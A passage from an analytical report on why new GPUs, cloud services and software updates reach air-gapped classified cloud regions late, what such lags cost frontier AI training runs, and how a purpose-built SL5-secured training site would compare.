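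An isolated region probably gets an update after most other regions, since faults are harder to fix there. Amazon's patent *Specialized cloud provider regions for availability-sensitive workloads* describes a similar approach, in which certain regions receive updates last and over a fairly long period, so that defects appear in other regions first. The patent is about customers who can't tolerate outages, not classified work. It is not public whether Amazon deliberately delays updates to its classified regions.

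The provider then packages the update for transfer. Palantir (2023), which runs its own software on Secret networks, scans every release for publicly known vulnerabilities, and its security staff decide which flaws are serious enough to block it. Its Apollo software prepares an export, operations staff transfer it under the Secret network's rules, and Apollo installs it automatically on the other side. Palantir advertises an average of 3.5 minutes to change a service, but gives no separate figure for changes that cross an air gap.

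Google's *Update and patch device*, a manual for a small air-gapped appliance, describes the steps in more detail. An operator downloads the package, checks its digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered it, and copies it to a USB drive. The operator then carries the drive to a machine inside the isolated environment and checks the signature again. The upgrade command loads the new software into a local store, then updates the management system, services, operating systems, network switch and storage in that order. Each step must finish before the next begins, so a failed operating system update also delays the switch and storage updates.

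USB drives would be a slow way to supply a region with dozens of services. By 2020 Amazon also had Diode, which AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes as a way to control data flowing into its classified regions. Diode is a cross-domain system, which controls the transfer of data between networks of different security levels without joining them. Users put files in S3 storage, and Diode delivers them to the other side. Amazon was still hiring for the team that runs such systems in October 2025, according to its listing *Sr. System Development Engineer, AWS Cross Domain Services*. Amazon has not published how it inspects the files, how much data it can move in a day, or whether its own software releases use the same route as customers' data.

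The rules may also restrict who can start a transfer. Microsoft (2019) describes a Defense Department project, involving an unclassified network, in which staff could pull code into a more sensitive environment but nobody could push it there from a less sensitive one. If classified regions have the same rule, a commercial team can't send in a finished release and has to wait for someone inside to fetch it. Everfox's *Accelerating Software Adoption through Secure Pathways* (2025) promotes a link between its cross-domain equipment and Palantir's transfer software as a way to reduce "manual coordination", so people evidently still spend time arranging transfers.

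### What happens when an update fails inside

In isolated regions, Amazon has to run separate copies of the tools it uses to install software in ordinary regions. Amazon describes these regions in one job advertisement as places "where standard commercial tooling doesn't exist". The engineers there handle deployment, integration testing and configuration. In Amazon's description of a typical day, an engineer traces a failed deployment to a configuration mismatch.

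Much of this work was still manual in 2025. Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* describes a team that replaces expiring credentials, maintains servers and deploys software from secure facilities. Amazon wanted recruits who could find and automate frequent manual tasks. Its *Systems Development Engineer, ADC2S* (2025) describes "zero-touch" deployment in dedicated regions as a vision, partly to deploy new features faster.

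Developers outside the region also learn much less about a failure. In the commercial cloud they can watch errors as they happen, and AWS told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that its approach to software depends on "constant feedback provided by operations". An isolated region can't send that feedback automatically. Oracle promises "zero automated data egress" from its own air-gapped system. At Amazon, cleared engineers keep the services running and pass what AWS calls "insight into the air-gapped operations" to the teams that own the software. How much of an error log they may pass on is not public. A log can contain users' names or file titles, so someone probably has to review or rewrite it first.

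Suppose a provider transfers updates once a month and one fails on arrival. The developers get a usable description of the fault after a week and need another week to write and test a fix. The fix is ready on day 14 but can't be transferred until day 30. Three failures in a row would delay the update by three months, though the developers would spend only three weeks on fixes. A provider can presumably arrange an urgent transfer for a dangerous flaw. Even with monthly transfers, it would take 24 consecutive failures to cause the two-year median lag for standard servers, so slow transfers alone are a poor explanation for it.

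Better testing beforehand would avoid some of these failures, but most developers can't get into the region. Digital Age Experts' *Emulation of cloud computing service regions* proposes an emulator that intercepts a program's request to an air-gapped region, rewrites it and sends it to an ordinary region. The emulator could catch a wrong address or a missing setting, but it could not show whether the real region has enough servers or the right version of a service.

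### Hidden dependencies

Cloud services constantly call one another. A database may use one service to identify the user, another to get an encryption key and a third to record an error. Developers can easily overlook these calls in a commercial region, where the other services are already running, but in an isolated region the calls fail if those services are missing.

An engineer at Oracle writes that a service commonly depends on 40 to 50 features of other services. Two Amazon employees, Don McGarry and Michelle Thissen, described similar dependencies in a talk transcribed by Kazuya (*AWS re:Invent 2025*). EC2 looks like one product to customers but consists of a couple of hundred internal services. McGarry said that a complete map of their dependencies would be out of date the next day because every team keeps changing its code. Amazon therefore starts services in groups of perhaps 20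 to 50 and lets each one retry until the others respond. If three-quarters of them work, engineers repair the rest. In a classified region, those engineers need clearances and can't simply give the service's developers remote access.

Some cloud services depend on each other. EC2 stores data in S3, and S3 runs on EC2, so neither can start first. Amazon solves this by building the first copy of a new region inside an existing one, where a temporary server supplies network addresses, certificates and software packages. Amazon starts the identity service first, then EC2, then S3 and the rest. Once the new region can run by itself, Amazon cuts its connection to the existing one. Oracle uses a similar temporary environment.

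The first region on a classified network is not allowed to connect to any existing region, so the provider presumably has to bring in everything the temporary environment needs. The provider could then use the first region to set up a second. Amazon may have used Secret-East to set up Secret-West, but it has not said how it built either.

Moving into a separate partition also breaks connections that customers usually rely on. According to AWS's *Appendix C*, Amazon's cost reports, budgets and parts of its software marketplace operate from a single region, which an isolated region can't reach. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) describes similar problems in another Amazon partition. Customers there get separate accounts and invoices, and can't load packaged programs from their existing Amazon storage. They can use a public store on the internet instead, which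 isn't an option for customers in a classified region.

Third-party software can fail in an isolated region even if the Amazon service it needs is working. Gigamon's *Configure Custom Settings for AWS Secret and Top Secret Regions* warns that a different authority may sign the certificates in these regions, so users have to set the software to trust it. Gigamon also describes an extra access system between a vendor's software and Amazon's identity service. The software has to provide details such as the user's agency and role to get temporary credentials, and has to renew them before they expire.

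The delays don't simply add up, because a provider can work on several dependencies at once. A service can launch when the last one it requires is ready:

launch date = latest arrival date among the required services + time to install the new service

Take a hypothetical document-search service that needs identity, encryption keys and a database, and takes one month to install.

| Plan | Identity ready | Keys ready | Database ready | Search launches |
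|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Month 2 | Month 5 | Month 11 | Month 12 |
| Keys arrive 3 months earlier | Month 2 | Month 2 | Month 11 | Month 12 |
| Database arrives 5 months earlier | Month 2 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |

The database determines when search can launch, so finishing the keys sooner would not bring the launch forward. The search team could finish its own work in month 1 and still have to wait almost a year.

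A long list of dependencies can delay a service even if each one is reliable. If a service needs 40 features and each has an independent 99% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 40 are ready is about 67%. Oracle reduces this risk by marking some features as optional, so that a service can launch without them at reduced functionality. If the search service could work without the database at first, it could launch in month 6. Bedrock's opening in the Top Secret cloud without Agents or Knowledge Bases may be an example of this approach.

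### How a GPU server gets in

A GPU server needs all this software too, but the provider must first decide to send the server to the isolated region. Cleared engineers at Amazon handle AI service launches in air-gapped regions "from ordering hardware to deploying software", according to Amazon's *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*. AWS also expects the head of its classified data centers to work with the company's supply-chain and procurement teams on new capacity. The classified regions therefore probably compete with commercial ones for the same deliveries. Amazon does not publish how it divides scarce chips between them.

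A provider has a financial reason to favor commercial regions over classified ones. Suppose 1,000 GPUs rent for $3 an hour each. If commercial customers use them 90% of the time, the provider earns about $24 million a year. If a smaller group of agencies uses them 40% of the time, the provider earns $10.5 million. An agency can remove this disadvantage by promising to pay for the GPUs whether it uses them or not.

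The provider then has to make sure that nobody has tampered with the equipment. Servers contain firmware, small programs that run beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software may miss a change. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, includes threats to the firmware that starts the machine and to the firmware on the baseboard management controller, a separate small computer through which administrators control the server. The draft leaves the supply chain, the building and the cooling to a related project. Cloud providers don't publish which checks they make on servers for classified regions or how long those checks delay a shipment.

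The Oracle engineer writes that trained staff have to set up the power, cooling, racks and cables, and that automating this work is nearly impossible with current technology. In a classified building, those workers also need clearances or an escort.

Newer GPUs can be difficult to fit into an older building. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and fans can cool it. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, which draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. If a secure room can supply and cool 15 kilowatts per rack, a single NVL72 rack needs the power and cooling meant for eight. The provider would have to install pumps, pipes and heavier power lines. Any new opening in the walls of an accredited facility could also require a security review, because sound or electronic signals might escape through it.

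Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs in air-cooled eight-GPU servers, which don't require such a conversion. A provider with an older building could install those first and add the larger systems once it has a new building. The power and liquid cooling capacity of Amazon's classified data centers is not public.

Responsibility for the building depends on the product. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*, customers who have an Oracle region in their own data center provide the space, power and cooling, while Oracle maintains the racks and firmware. Oracle could therefore have servers ready to ship and still have to wait for the customer to finish electrical work.

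Once the server has power, it needs compatible drivers, firmware and communication software. A new GPU may need a newer driver, which may in turn need a newer operating system. All of this software must go through the same controlled transfer as any other update. If one piece is missing or is the wrong version, the new server may sit idle while previous-generation machines keep working.

Repair is also slower behind an air gap. Operators of ordinary data centers can return a failed part to the manufacturer for repair or fault analysis, but operators of classified systems normally destroy a failed drive that has held secret data. GPU memory loses its contents when powered off, but other chips on the board can keep firmware and settings. Amazon does not publish its rules for failed GPUs from classified regions.

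The operator can avoid long interruptions by keeping spares on site:

spares needed = failures per month × months to get a replacement

If 5% of the GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 fail each year, about 42 will need replacing each month. With a three-month wait for deliveries, the operator needs about 125 spare GPUs to cover average losses, and more to be safe. If failed GPUs can never leave the region, the operator also has to buy 500 new ones a year instead of getting some repaired. Spares are expensive, but they keep the cluster running, so repair restrictions should affect the cluster's cost more than its opening date.

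### Demand and the cost of a second copy

Running a service in an isolated region takes a separate team. AWS advertises for cleared engineers to support its Top Secret services around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on site at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. At the advertised base pay of $105,200 to $188,200, five engineers cost roughly $530,000 to $940,000 a year, not counting servers or buildings. One team can support several services, which reduces the cost of each.

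In a commercial region, thousands of customers can share the cost of running a service. In a classified region, a service that costs $2 million a year to run would cost each agency $100,000 if 20 agencies used it, but $1 million if only two did. A provider will therefore start with the services that many agencies need, or that one agency will pay a great deal for.

Providers also prioritize some services over others in ordinary regions. AWS opens a new region with a core set of services and says a second group usually follows within 12 months. The Secret Region opened in 2017, yet nine years later it still lacked approval for more than half of the listed services. The usual staged rollout can't explain such a long gap, but a lack of paying customers could.

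If this explanation is right, products in high demand should arrive sooner. The H100 reached the Secret Region in about half the time a standard server took, and Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 arrived even faster. AWS has also advertised for an engineer to pursue "Model Parity" by helping AI companies package, test and deploy their models in GovCloud and classified regions. The engineer would also report missing features that prevent outside companies from moving in.

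The quick arrival of the models is weaker evidence of demand than the quick arrival of the H100, because a model is also easier to move than most products. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes Palantir's plan to bring Nvidia's Nemotron models into air-gapped systems. Because the models are open, Palantir can get the files without negotiating access to a secret product, and its software already runs on classified networks. Such a model might arrive quickly even if few agencies had asked for it.

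Demand doesn't guarantee fast deployment either. Agencies wanted language models, but Bedrock took 26 months to reach the Secret Region. In 2025 Amazon was hiring engineers to deploy Rekognition, its image-recognition service, in air-gapped regions. A year later Rekognition lacked approval for Secret data, though Amazon may have installed it at the Top Secret level. Providers probably work first on the products their customers most want, but missing software, the lack of a suitable building or a pending approval can still delay those products.

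New customers could help pay for a larger catalog of services. NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, plans to connect its laboratories and factories through the secret cloud it set up with Amazon in June (NNSA, 2026). It does not say whether this cloud shares equipment and staff with the Secret Region. If it does, the agency's spending could make it worthwhile for Amazon to add more services for all the region's customers. If it doesn't, Amazon has another separate cloud to keep up to date.

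## What a lag of months costs a frontier training run

The H100 reached Amazon's Secret Region 386 days, or about 12.7 months, after its commercial release. The cost of such a delay depends on how fast the frontier, meaning the largest and most capable AI systems of the day, moves in the meantime. If a quantity at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, a site that is L months behind has this share of it:

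share of the frontier = g^(−L/12)

If the quantity doubles every year, a site six months behind has 71% of what the frontier has, and a site a year behind has half. The frontier's lead is the reciprocal, g^(L/12), which is 2 for the site a year behind.

Training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, grows fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has grown by a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a plausible range of 4 to 6. AI chip performance per dollar has grown much more slowly, by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The table also uses slightly lower round numbers, 4.5 and 1.4, for illustration.

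Comparing two generations of Nvidia hardware gives a rough estimate of how fast performance per watt improves. An H100 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, and a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack draws about 1.67. If the Blackwell chip is twice as fast, it does 1.5 times as much work per watt. Amazon began renting out Blackwell GPUs 22 months after it began renting out H100s, so on that assumption performance per watt improved by about 25% a year.

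| Quantity | Yearly growth | Frontier's lead after 12.7 months | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | 5 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Training compute (illustrative) | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20% |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 1.5 | 66% |
| Chip performance per dollar (illustrative) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Chip performance per watt | 1.25 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Software efficiency | 3 | 3.2 | 31% |

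### Old chips cost less than a small site

Training compute grows mainly because companies spend more on it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in chips, the only factor that depends on the chips' age, gives 5.2, close to the measured 5-fold annual growth in compute.

A site with year-old chips and an up-to-date budget therefore loses a factor of about 1.4 in compute. It loses the full factor of 4.9 only if its budget is also a year out of date. For example, if a frontier company spends $10 billion on chips for a run, an isolated site that spends the same on chips from 12.7 months earlier gets 70% of the compute. Its share would fall to 20% only if it spent about $2.9 billion.

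A classified cloud's size could easily be a bigger problem than its lag. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Amazon and Nvidia's planned 100,000 GPUs for Secret and higher work would have about 13% of that capacity if each matched two H100s, and they would be divided among several regions.

Fivefold growth may not last. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies can't outgrow that supply forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests they may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. At 2.5-fold growth, a site 12.7 months behind in size would face a 2.6-fold lead instead of a 4.9-fold one.

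Individual data centers may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 some 14 months earlier. An isolated project confined to one site would compete with data centers whose capacity roughly doubles each year, unless its rivals spread their training runs across several sites.

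### Chips improve in steps

The yearly rate for chips averages long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Nearly all of the delay before H100s reached the Secret Region fell in the flat stretch, so an agency that got them in August 2024 had chips about as good as any a commercial buyer could rent that month.

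Nine months later the B200 went on sale, with up to twice the performance of AWS's best H200 server. The site's disadvantage per chip therefore rose in one day from almost nothing to a factor of about 2, whereas the smooth formula gives a constant factor of 1.4.

The wait before August 2024 had a different effect, because it left Secret customers with slower GPU servers. AWS told them that P5 servers were up to four times as fast as its previous GPU servers and cut training costs by up to 40%. Customers with the older servers could therefore have needed up to four times as many to finish in the same time, but paid up to about 1.7 times as much, because each older server was cheaper. The wait would have been a bigger problem for projects short of floor space or power than for those short only of money.

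Raw speed also understates how much newer chips help with some of the work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. Inference means running a trained model, here mostly for agents. It also matters for a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. An old chip could fall further behind in that stage than in the first, where the model only learns to predict text.

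A site also falls further behind after it opens. If its owner replaces the chips every R months, the site is L months behind on the day new chips arrive and L + R months behind just before the next delivery. On average it is this far behind:

average lag = L + R/2

If each new accelerator arrives 12.7 months late, as the H100 did, and is replaced after 24 months, the average lag is 24.7 months. At 1.4-fold yearly growth, the frontier's lead is a factor of 1.4 when an accelerator arrives, grows to 2.8 by the time it is replaced, and is typically about 2.

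Commercial data centers also keep their chips for years. If a rival replaces its chips on the same cycle, the R/2 cancels out and only L remains. The full average applies when the rival puts each big run on a newly built cluster, which is closer to how the frontier has grown.

### Software that arrives late

Better methods reduce the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this software efficiency improves about threefold a year. The estimate starts from the price of running models at a fixed benchmark score, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper then uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusts for falling hardware prices.

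That method measures the cost of running models, so its result may not apply to training. But estimates made in other ways are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, and with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

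If progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a site that gets every improvement 30 days late needs about 9% more compute than the frontier. A two-year delay, the median for standard servers in the Secret Region, would require nine times the frontier's compute.

The average-lag formula also applies to software. If each release takes 30 days to check and transfer, and transfers happen once a month, an improvement waits 45 days on average. The monthly schedule raises the penalty from 9% to about 14%.

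Some estimates of software progress are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. At that rate, a site whose methods were 30 days old would need about 40% more compute to reach the same level. But the same estimate implies that a site with current methods could match a year-old frontier model with about a sixtieth of the original compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested dozens of statistical models and found a wide range of rates compatible with the data, which is a good reason not to rely on any one estimate.

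A site would also have to import new training data along with code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a site that updated its code every year but kept its 2019 data would have missed the larger one. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

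Multiplying the losses from compute and software assumes they are independent, which isn't entirely true. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, and their experiments suggest that much of the rest comes from methods that help more as runs get bigger.

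*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grew evenly between those points, a site with a fifth of the frontier's compute would get about a sixth less from the method. This loss is modest compared with the shortfall in compute.

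### Has software progress sped up?

Progress may already be faster than threefold a year. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures the model's errors on text it has not seen, so lower is better.

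The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On this measure, being one month behind now means as large a gap in loss as being seven months behind did in 2025.

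Putting that sevenfold increase straight into the lag formula would be a mistake, because threefold yearly progress at 7.1 times the speed would be more than 2,000-fold a year. The loss reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, and the earlier trend line was unusually flat, which inflates the ratio. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blogger's review of the data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later stages of training that the loss doesn't capture.

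The jump may also be a one-time recovery. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. That seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, and results from a few more models would help distinguish the two. Don't Worry About the Vase also raises doubts about the measurement, since the test sample was small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into units during the period, but still considers the acceleration probably real.

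Pretraining is only part of software progress. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that it leaves out reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that downloadable models with the same pretraining loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall.

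Broader measures show a smaller speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of its four metrics since reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

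If software efficiency gains have sped up by the same amount, efficiency now improves ninefold a year instead of threefold. The penalty for a 30-day delay would then be 20% rather than 9%, with a range of 12% to 31%. METR's estimate covers Anthropic's progress as a whole, so applying it to software alone is a guess, but it is much safer to plan around than the sevenfold change in loss. A software transfer delay that looked tolerable in 2025 could carry about twice the penalty in 2026.

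### How far behind the models would be

A factor of 1.4 in compute is hard to picture. It becomes easier to judge as the time the frontier needs to gain that much. A model's performance depends roughly on compute multiplied by software efficiency. At the illustrative rates, the product grows 4.5 × 3, or 13.5-fold, each year, so:

months behind = 12 × ln(frontier's lead) ÷ ln(13.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the lead covers compute and software together.

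| Isolated site | Frontier's lead | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 12.7 months late, everything else current | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| The same, with software 30 days late | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| H100s against an equal number of B200s | 2 | 3.2 |
| Chips and size 12.7 months late, software current | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Chips, size and software 12.7 months late | 15.7 | 12.7 |

A year-long hardware lag would put a site's models less than two months behind if its budget and software kept up, because newer chips contribute only a small part of the frontier's yearly progress.

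The gap between downloadable and closed models gives a sense of scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best downloadable one. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

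The gap is somewhat wider by other measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. The true gap is probably wider, because companies may have had stronger private models before they released the ones in these comparisons.

A site that was behind only in chips would stay ahead of Kimi. If its size were also a year out of date, it would be more than seven months behind, and anyone could download a better model than the one the site was protecting. Agencies might still want such a model, for instance to train it on secret data, but they would have little reason to isolate it just to keep its general abilities from being stolen.

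Size is thus the assumption that matters most, followed by whether software arrives promptly. Faster software progress reduces the lag from a chip shortfall but increases the lag from late software. If software efficiency improves ninefold a year, the same chip shortfall puts a site 1.2 months behind instead of 1.6, because the frontier needs less time to gain a factor of 1.4. A 30-day software delay, however, adds about 0.6 months instead of 0.4, and the equivalent loss of compute also grows.

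### What more chips or longer runs can buy back

The simplest way to make up for older chips is to buy more of them. Making up a lead of 1.4 takes about 43% more of the older chips, and so 43% more money. Frontier spending grows by that much in less than four months.

Power may be harder to obtain than money. If a Blackwell GPU is twice as fast as an H100, matching 60,000 Blackwells would take 120,000 H100s. The Blackwells would draw about 100 megawatts, at 1.67 kilowatts each, and the H100s would draw 150. With only 100 megawatts available, the site could run 80,000 H100s and would have two-thirds of the compute, whatever its owner's budget. Extra chips can make up for missing software or data only in large numbers. A site whose software was a year behind would need three times the compute.

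A site can make up the lost compute without additional chips by training for longer. To make up a factor of 1.43, a 90-day run would have to last 128 days, which would delay its model by 38 days. The recovered compute is worth about 50 days of frontier progress, so the site gains only 12 days. A 180-day run would need another 77 days, more than the recovered compute is worth, so the site would do better to accept the smaller run. The break-even point is a run of about 117 days.

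Frontier companies also have less and less room to lengthen their training runs. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and overtake a run that began too early. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Making up a factor of 4.9 by training longer would stretch even a 90-day run to 441 days, well past that limit, so a site with too few chips has to get more.

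## Whether a purpose-built isolated training site would have the same lag

A company that built an isolated site only to train its own models could probably avoid most of the two-year delay that standard servers have had in Amazon's Secret Region, because it would need few cloud services and could order the newest chips directly. It would still have to control incoming software and data, construct a secure building and check its hardware. The most detailed public proposal for such a site also requires security features that current AI chips partly lack, and waiting for chips that have them could cause a delay that classified clouds don't have.

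### The SL5 Standard

The proposal is for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that RAND (2024) defined in a report on protecting model weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and Level 2 is meant to stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 4 adds most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states.

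In a conference talk, *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing Level 2 or getting to Level 3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

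The draft, version 0.1, borrows heavily from the rules for classified systems. Its building requirements come from ICD 705, and the task force plans to base the complete standard on IL6. An SL5 site would therefore be much like a classified cloud, except that it would protect one company's models instead of government secrets.

The site's network would have no connection to outside networks, but it could join several buildings, including offices in a city, over encrypted links. Areas of the network called Weight Enclaves would hold the protected models and every system that works directly with their weights, including the training cluster. Only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed could run in these enclaves. Researchers would write and try out code elsewhere on the isolated network. AI models could also run experiments there, in confined environments, before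 people had fully reviewed the code.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Model weights are large, so even an intruder who got past every other defense would need a long time to send them out. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. The company would have to use encrypted drives to move anything that exceeded the limit.

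Data from outside would wait in a separate staging area while software checked it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. The draft's overview also calls for human review, but its detailed rules require people to review only what the software flags or can't classify, and allow them to check a sample of that material.

### Which causes of lag carry over

The table compares the causes of delay in classified clouds with what a company would face at its own SL5 site.

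| Cause of delay | At a purpose-built site | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large catalog of services | Mostly avoided | One user needs only the software for training and research |
| Too few paying customers | Avoided | The owner has already decided to pay |
| Competition for new chips | Much reduced | The owner can send its best chips there |
| Government sponsor and authorization | Avoided, unless the government gets involved | The company's own security chief can accredit the site |
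| Secure construction | Remains | Affects the opening date more than later upgrades |
| Hardware inspection | Remains, probably stricter | The assumed attacker can tamper with the supply chain |
| Software import | Remains for outside software | Code needs testing and signing before it enters an enclave |
| Data screening | Remains, on a much larger scale | Training needs far more outside data than most agency software |
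| Vetted staff | Remains in another form | Private vetting replaces government clearances |
| Chips with special security features | New | Current accelerators don't meet all the requirements |

The causes that a purpose-built site would avoid probably account for much of the lag in classified clouds. More than half the services on Amazon's Defense Department list still lack approval for Secret data, but a company training one model at a time wouldn't need most of them. Guo and Tomlinson describe the software it would need, including drivers for the chips, libraries such as PyTorch for building models, and a scheduler such as Slurm to divide the work among machines. A frontier company already runs all of this software and could install the same versions at the isolated site.

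The owner could also put the site first in line for new chips. During the H100 shortage, Amazon had to choose between its Secret Region and its commercial customers. An AI company would presumably want its best hardware wherever it trains its best model. Isolation alone doesn't prevent early delivery, since US nuclear weapons laboratories have received new chips early for supercomputers that do classified work.

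If the company ordered chips at the same time as its competitors and spent an extra month inspecting them, its chips would lag by one month. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, so the site would have about 3% less compute for its money, which would put its models roughly four days behind.

A purpose-built site might not have to wait separately for government approval, because the draft lets a company's chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. This saves time but makes the accreditation somewhat less credible, since the person granting it works for the company that wants the site open. Thiergart and colleagues list whether it gives meaningful assurance as an open question. They also doubt that private vetting of staff is enough against such a capable attacker. A company that sought clearances or accreditation from the government might have to wait in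 the same queues as a cloud provider.

A purpose-built site also has no settled security standards to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of sites where one company trains frontier models, found that the common standards were not designed for this use. Operators have to treat such a site as an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026 to prepare the way for federal guidelines it had not yet finished. Improvising would mostly delay the first site, since a second could copy what worked.

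### Construction time and the one-building limit

Secure facilities can take years to build and accredit, according to another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank IAPS, points out that including security features in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. That favors a new building over a converted one.

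A site that takes three years to build can still open with current hardware if the company orders its accelerators to arrive in the last few months. If it has to choose the chip model at the start because the power, cooling and shielding depend on it, the hardware could be nearly three years old on opening day. The SL5 draft requires shielded cabinets for the systems that handle protected models, to block the electronic signals those systems give off. A new generation of servers with a different shape or cooling system might need new cabinets, so the company would do well to plan for designs it hasn't seen yet.

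The one-building limit could set the isolated site back more than late chips would, because it restricts how many chips a training run can use. If a competitor linked two data centers, each as large as the isolated site, for one run, it would have twice the compute, and the isolated site's models would be about three months behind. A very large building would avoid the problem, as long as the company could get enough power to it.

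Splitting the run between two isolated buildings would be difficult. The chips in a training run normally share their results every few seconds. Even one exchange every ten seconds would mean 8,640 a day, far too many to make by carrying drives back and forth. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day. They say the limit could rule out training across several sites, and ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could be made safe enough.

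### Software and data still have to come in

A classified cloud gets nearly all its software from teams outside it. A frontier company could move its own researchers onto the isolated network, so that much of its new code would be written there and wouldn't need importing. Staff could also read about a new method on an ordinary computer and write their own version inside the network.

Updates to drivers, libraries and other outside software would still have to cross the air gap. The company would know which updates its training run needed, so it could import them much faster than a cloud provider that has to support a whole catalog. Even so, a 30-day delay would raise the compute needed for a given result by 9% to 20%.

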